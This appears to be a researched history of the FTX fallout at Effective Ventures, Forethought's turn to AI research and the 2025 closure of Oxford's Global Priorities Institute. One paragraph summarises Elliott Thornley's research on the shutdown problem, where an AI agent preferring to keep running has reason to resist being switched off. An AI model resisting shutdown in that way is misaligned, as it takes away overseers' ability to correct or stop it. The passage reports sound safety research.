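| November 2022 | The FTX Foundation, a funder of Forethought's parent charity, files for bankruptcy protection |
| November 2023 | The charity's trustees decide to make all its projects independent |
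| 16 April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closes |
| Mid-2024 | Forethought's new team starts work |
| 1 December 2024 | Eva Vivalt says she is leaving as GPI's director |
| 28 February 2025 | Forethought leaves the charity |
| End of July 2025 | GPI closes |

GPI was still sharing an office with Effective Ventures in March 2025, when the charity's trustees signed their report for the year to June 2024. GPI's closure is easy to misdate to 2024 because the foundation and FHI, which shared a faculty and a building with GPI, both came to an end that year. The charity's accounts for the year to June 2025 do not help to date the closure. In them, the trustees list both institutes as affiliates during that year and write that both "have since ceased operations", although FHI had closed before the year began.

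### The charity breaks up

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, collapsed in November 2022. An American court later convicted FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into Effective Ventures UK in December 2022. In May 2024, the Commission reported that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's money and met their legal duties.

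The British charity and its American sister settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate for $26,786,503. According to Effective Ventures, this was all the money they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity's share was £3,340,021, so the American charity must have paid most of the settlement. The British charity paid its share from a separate ring-fenced fund, so the money didn't come from Forethought's fund or GPI's.

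In November 2023, two months after MacAskill left the board, the trustees decided to turn every project into an independent body. They wrote only that this would best serve the charity's purposes. In the public announcement, which also covered the settlement, Effective Ventures said that many projects were now well established and would benefit from structures designed for their own needs, and that the events of the previous year had made the drawbacks of centralisation "much more salient". Projects in one legal entity share its liabilities, so a claim over money given to one of them can threaten the others. FTX's collapse therefore affected the charity's thinking, and the settlement affected the timing, but the charity did not present FTX as the sole cause.

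The charity expected the process to take one to two years. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, left on 1 February 2024, and the Centre for the Governance of AI followed on 15 November. Forethought left a month before 80,000 Hours. The charity's income fell from £62.0 million in 2022–23 to £12.1 million in 2024–25, and the trustees now expect to wind it down in 2026 or later. They also decided against sponsoring new projects, so the charity could not have housed another project like the Forethought Foundation.

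GPI belonged to the university, so its legal position did not change. But the charity that provided its office was giving up property. The charity's future lease commitments fell from about £3.5 million in June 2024 to £55,261 a year later.

### Forethought becomes an AI research group

Forethought changed direction while still inside the charity. In the year to June 2024, its staff did exploratory research on the transition to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people at almost all intellectual work. They then made this the project's central focus, drafted a research agenda and recruited new people, including an executive director. Some of the old work continued. Effective Ventures also reports that Forethought promoted new translations of *What We Owe the Future* that year.

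The new group grew out of a series of seminars. It dates its start to mid-2024 and names MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar as its co-founders. They announced it in early 2025, together with the paper "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion". An intelligence explosion would happen if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up, so that each generation helped build a better one sooner. The group wanted to study the problems this could cause besides AI systems having the wrong goals. These included new weapons, dictatorship and the question of what rights to give digital beings. By the time it left the charity, the group had also prepared papers on how an intelligence explosion might unfold and on precedents for governing advanced AI internationally.

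When a reader asked whether the old foundation had stopped operating, a member of the group replied that in most relevant senses it had. The group was a new team and saw its work as a new project. The fellowships and the foundation's public presence were gone, and what remained was mainly legal and administrative. The founders had built on the old foundation because it helped them start operating. MacAskill was the main personal link between the two. The group kept the name because it had considered about 500 others and liked none better, and it apologised for the confusion.

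The group dropped the foundation's academic mission. Its founders said they drew inspiration from FHI and from Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, which had written long reports on questions such as when advanced AI might arrive. They did not mention GPI as a model. They planned to write for specialists in think tanks, companies and government, and to publish mostly on their own website, whereas GPI's researchers had written mainly for philosophy and economics journals.

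Forethought's budget changed much less than its work. The charity spent £380,550 from Forethought's fund in 2024–25. If it spent all of that in the eight months before Forethought left, the annual rate was about £571,000, close to the previous year's level. The trustees of Effective Ventures also kept the fund's old description in the 2024–25 accounts, including its support for people doing global priorities research. That description is probably broad enough to cover research on AI.

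According to the EA Forum wiki, the foundation shut down in 2024 and should not be confused with the new group, which the wiki calls "Forethought Research". The charity's trustees describe a single project that adopted a new focus. Both accounts are defensible, because the wiki is describing the foundation's activities and the trustees its legal base. "Shut down" is probably the better short answer, since students could no longer apply for a fellowship and most of the people were new, but it leaves out that the fund, the name and the founder carried over.

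### GPI's last research

GPI was broadening its work while Forethought was narrowing its own to AI. On 29 November 2024 the Global Priorities Institute (2024) released separate research agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology, replacing a combined agenda for philosophy and economics. The philosophy agenda had sections on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI and on minds and wellbeing. The second focused on animals and digital minds, which are computer systems that might have experiences or interests that matter morally.

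GPI's publications had already moved in this direction. Its final publication list has 34 different works under the headings for AI and digital minds, including some by affiliates and outside authors. All but two date from 2024 or later, though journals are slow to publish, so the research must have started somewhat earlier.

Elliott Thornley, for example, wrote several papers on the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable AI agent that will not resist when people try to switch it off. An agent that prefers to run for longer has a reason to prevent this. Thornley proposes giving agents incomplete preferences, so that they prefer one outcome to another only when they run equally long in both. He hopes that such an agent would not give up anything to delay its own shutdown. In psychology, Lucius Caviola and several co-authors studied what AI researchers and the public believe about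 whether AI systems could have experiences.

Not all GPI researchers accepted the premises of Forethought's new programme. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), David Thorstad argued against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are vastly more intelligent than people. The new Forethought took the possibility of a rapid version of this process seriously enough to organise its research around it.

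GPI had also taken on more of the foundation's original task. Vivalt said in December 2024 that GPI had been expanding its network outside Oxford and expected to have most of its impact that way. She described GPI's own economics and psychology groups as "stubs", with most of the work they supported happening elsewhere. By support, she mostly meant ideas, meetings and discussion rather than money, so GPI's new strategy did not replace the stipends the foundation had provided.

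### Why did GPI close?

In its closing notice, the Global Priorities Institute gave the date but no reason for the closure. It wrote that it had hosted 20 academic workshops in seven years and that a community of interested researchers would continue many threads of its work. Neither the Faculty of Philosophy nor GPI's best-known researchers seem to have publicly explained the decision since. The evidence about why GPI closed is therefore indirect, and most of it predates the closure.

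A reader commenting on the announcement of the new agendas pointed out that Open Philanthropy had listed no new grants to GPI since October 2023, and asked how GPI could afford a broader agenda. Vivalt agreed that the funding environment was "not as free as it was previously", but called the reader's picture misleading because Open Philanthropy was not GPI's only funder and a grant can pay for work many years after its date. She also said that GPI had skipped the 2024 fellowship because it took up a great deal of researchers' time at one point in the year, not to save money. Most of the programme's value, she said, came from the top few participants, whom GPI could still reach if it ran the programme less often. The reader accepted the correction.

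The dates of the grants suggest that a lack of funding may have contributed to GPI's closure. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant of June 2021 would have run out in about mid-2025, just before GPI closed, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have made another grant after the two of October 2023. But GPI closed at the end of July, which is also the end of Oxford's financial year and so a natural time to close an institute for any reason.

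GPI's fund at the charity does not settle the matter. It still held £268,159 on 30 June 2025, a month before the closure, but it had mostly covered office costs, so GPI could have had money left in it and still been unable to pay for new research posts. The fund's recorded income for that financial year was −£487,802, probably because Effective Ventures subtracts charges for central services from a project's income. The same practice may explain Forethought's negative income the year before.

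GPI was also losing its director. Vivalt had written in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to do the job. On 1 December 2024 she said that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, would be acting director. GPI does not seem to have announced a permanent successor. An institute with an acting director and many fixed-term posts is easier to close than one with a permanent head, but this does not show who decided to close GPI or when.

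The Faculty of Philosophy might have played a part, as it did at FHI, but FHI's explanation is poor evidence about GPI because the faculty evidently treated the two institutes differently. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. It said the faculty had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In those years, GPI advertised a senior post in 2021, received several large grants through the university and made new hires in AI and psychology under Vivalt. After FHI closed, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called GPI probably the closest thing to FHI still at Oxford.

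In late 2024 GPI was still planning a fellowship for the following summer and publishing agendas that had taken almost two years to prepare. This suggests that nobody had made a final decision to close it by then, or at least that most of the staff did not know about it. Tighter funding and the lack of a permanent director are the most likely causes of the closure on this evidence, but that is a guess.

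### What came after

No single organisation took over the two organisations' work. Some of GPI's researchers had left for other universities well before the closure, so their moves were not a result of it. *David Thorstad CV* lists an assistant professorship at Vanderbilt University from August 2023. When Vivalt became director, a commenter said that her predecessor, Hilary Greaves, was at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

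The workshops may have outlasted GPI, since organisers advertised a sixteenth one in Oxford for June 2026. The student funding is harder to replace. When GPI closed, it did not name a successor to the fellowship, and the new Forethought had ended its side of the programme. No other organisation seems to offer both a stipend for students at any university and supervision in global priorities research. Students can still look for general doctoral funding and for a supervisor interested in these topics, and there are probably more such supervisors now than in 2018.

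People in the effective altruism movement disagreed about how much they had lost. One wrote online that the movement now had almost no place at Oxford University. Others replied that an AI governance group at the university's Oxford Martin School, a student society and Forethought were all still in the city. The first writer answered that Forethought was a separate organisation and that the AI governance group had no direct affiliation with the movement.

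In the same discussion, someone asked whether a donation to the Forethought Foundation would support research like GPI's. A respondent said no, because Forethought had moved to AI, and added that none of the organisations GPI recommended on its closing page worked directly on the philosophy of setting priorities. The respondent suggested giving to groups such as GiveWell or following individual researchers. GiveWell's search for cost-effective charities helps donors but does not answer questions such as how much weight to give the far future.

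Vivalt seemed more hopeful in December 2024. She took it as a sign of the field's maturity that most global priorities research now happened at other institutions. If she is right, the research can survive without an institute. But professors scattered across many universities have less reason to organise things for the whole field, such as a summer programme or a working paper series.

Open Philanthropy's own research capacity shrank at about the same time. In 2025 it wound down a team meant to set priorities among global catastrophic risks. The team's former head said it had not really done cause prioritisation as most people understand it. The Worldview Investigations team also wound down that year, after its members left for other jobs.

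Forethought was still running and looking for money. At its launch, it had funding until about March 2026 from two unnamed wealthy donors, and it wanted another $1–2 million to hire researchers and reduce its reliance on those two donors. Its 2025 posts on the EA Forum included one on how a small group could use AI to seize power, one in October on why people might want to work at Forethought, and an appeal for donations in November.
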